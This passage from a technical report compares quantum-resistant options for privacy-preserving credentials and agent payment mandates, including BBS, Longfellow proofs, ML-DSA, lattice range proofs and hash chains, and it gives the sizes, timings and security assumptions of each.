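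Cryptographers disagree about whether to deploy BBS in the meantime. Flamini and colleagues consider it ready for a transitional period. Frigo and colleagues call it "not responsible" to deploy new elliptic-curve cryptography in 2026, and report that the EU, Apple and Google would rather avoid it. They are promoting a competing system, but the cost of switching twice is a serious objection, since a bank that spent years getting BBS hardware certified might have to replace it soon afterwards.

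That objection is stronger because NIST, the US standards agency, proposed in its November 2024 draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* to disallow ECDSA and other elliptic-curve signatures after 2035.

### Quantum-resistant proofs

Longfellow's proof relies only on a hash function, which Shor's algorithm does not break. Vega's proof uses elliptic curves and Crescent's uses pairings, so a quantum attacker could forge both. But if the mandate is signed with ECDSA, a quantum attacker can forge that signature and then generate a valid Longfellow proof from it.

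The signer therefore has to switch as well, most likely to ML-DSA, a US signature standard based on lattices. W3C published a first draft of quantum-resistant signature methods for credentials in June 2026, according to CADE's *W3C publishes first draft of quantum-resistant cryptosuites for verifiable credentials*. On a Mac with an M4 chip, Longfellow takes 858 milliseconds to prove possession of one ML-DSA signature, about 50 times as long as for ECDSA. A mandate needs two signatures, one from the signer and one from the agent, so proving possession of both could take up to 1.7 seconds.

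Lattice-based versions can also replace the commitment and the range proof. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and the schemes are secure because it is hard to find particular points near each other. Published lattice range proofs for numbers of this size take very roughly 10 kB, and complete credentials take tens or hundreds of kB.

| Method | Approximate size | What a forger would have to break |
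|---|---|---|
| BBS with a Bulletproof | 1.3 kB | Elliptic curves |
| Longfellow with ECDSA mandates | 300 kB | Elliptic curves |
| Longfellow with ML-DSA mandates | No published figure | Lattices or hashes |
| Lattice credential with a range proof | Tens to hundreds of kB | Lattices |
| Hash chains in an ML-DSA mandate | 6.4 kB | Lattices or hashes |

The last option includes a 231-byte HashWires proof, and most of its remaining size is two ML-DSA signatures and the agent's public key. Its only new cryptography is a standard that hardware makers are already adopting. It has the usual drawbacks of a hash chain, since the trusted surface must build the chain honestly and sellers can recognise the mandate.

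Many lattice systems use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which keeps keys small but may also give an attacker something to exploit. Designers want an attack's running time to grow exponentially with the size of the lattice. If the running time is only quasi-polynomial, it grows far more slowly, and enlarging the lattice adds much less security.

ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures, and ML-KEM, a standard for establishing encryption keys, both use structured lattices. NIST published them in August 2024, after cryptographers had spent years trying to break the candidates in a public selection process.

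Lattice credentials have not been through NIST's public review. Like ML-DSA, they often use structured lattices, but with different parameters and sometimes with newer assumptions that fewer people have studied, so each design needs its own check against the latest attacks. Until then, signing mandates with ML-DSA and proving the limit with hashes is the more cautious choice, because it relies on lattices only for a signature that went through that review.

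A signer could avoid lattices with SLH-DSA, a standard signature built from hashes. Checking a signature in its most compact version takes around 2,000 hashes. At Longfellow's speed of about 4 milliseconds per block of SHA-256, the agent would need at least eight seconds to prove one signature. It could do this while still looking for the shoes, but only if the software could prepare the signature part of the proof before the seller quoted a price.
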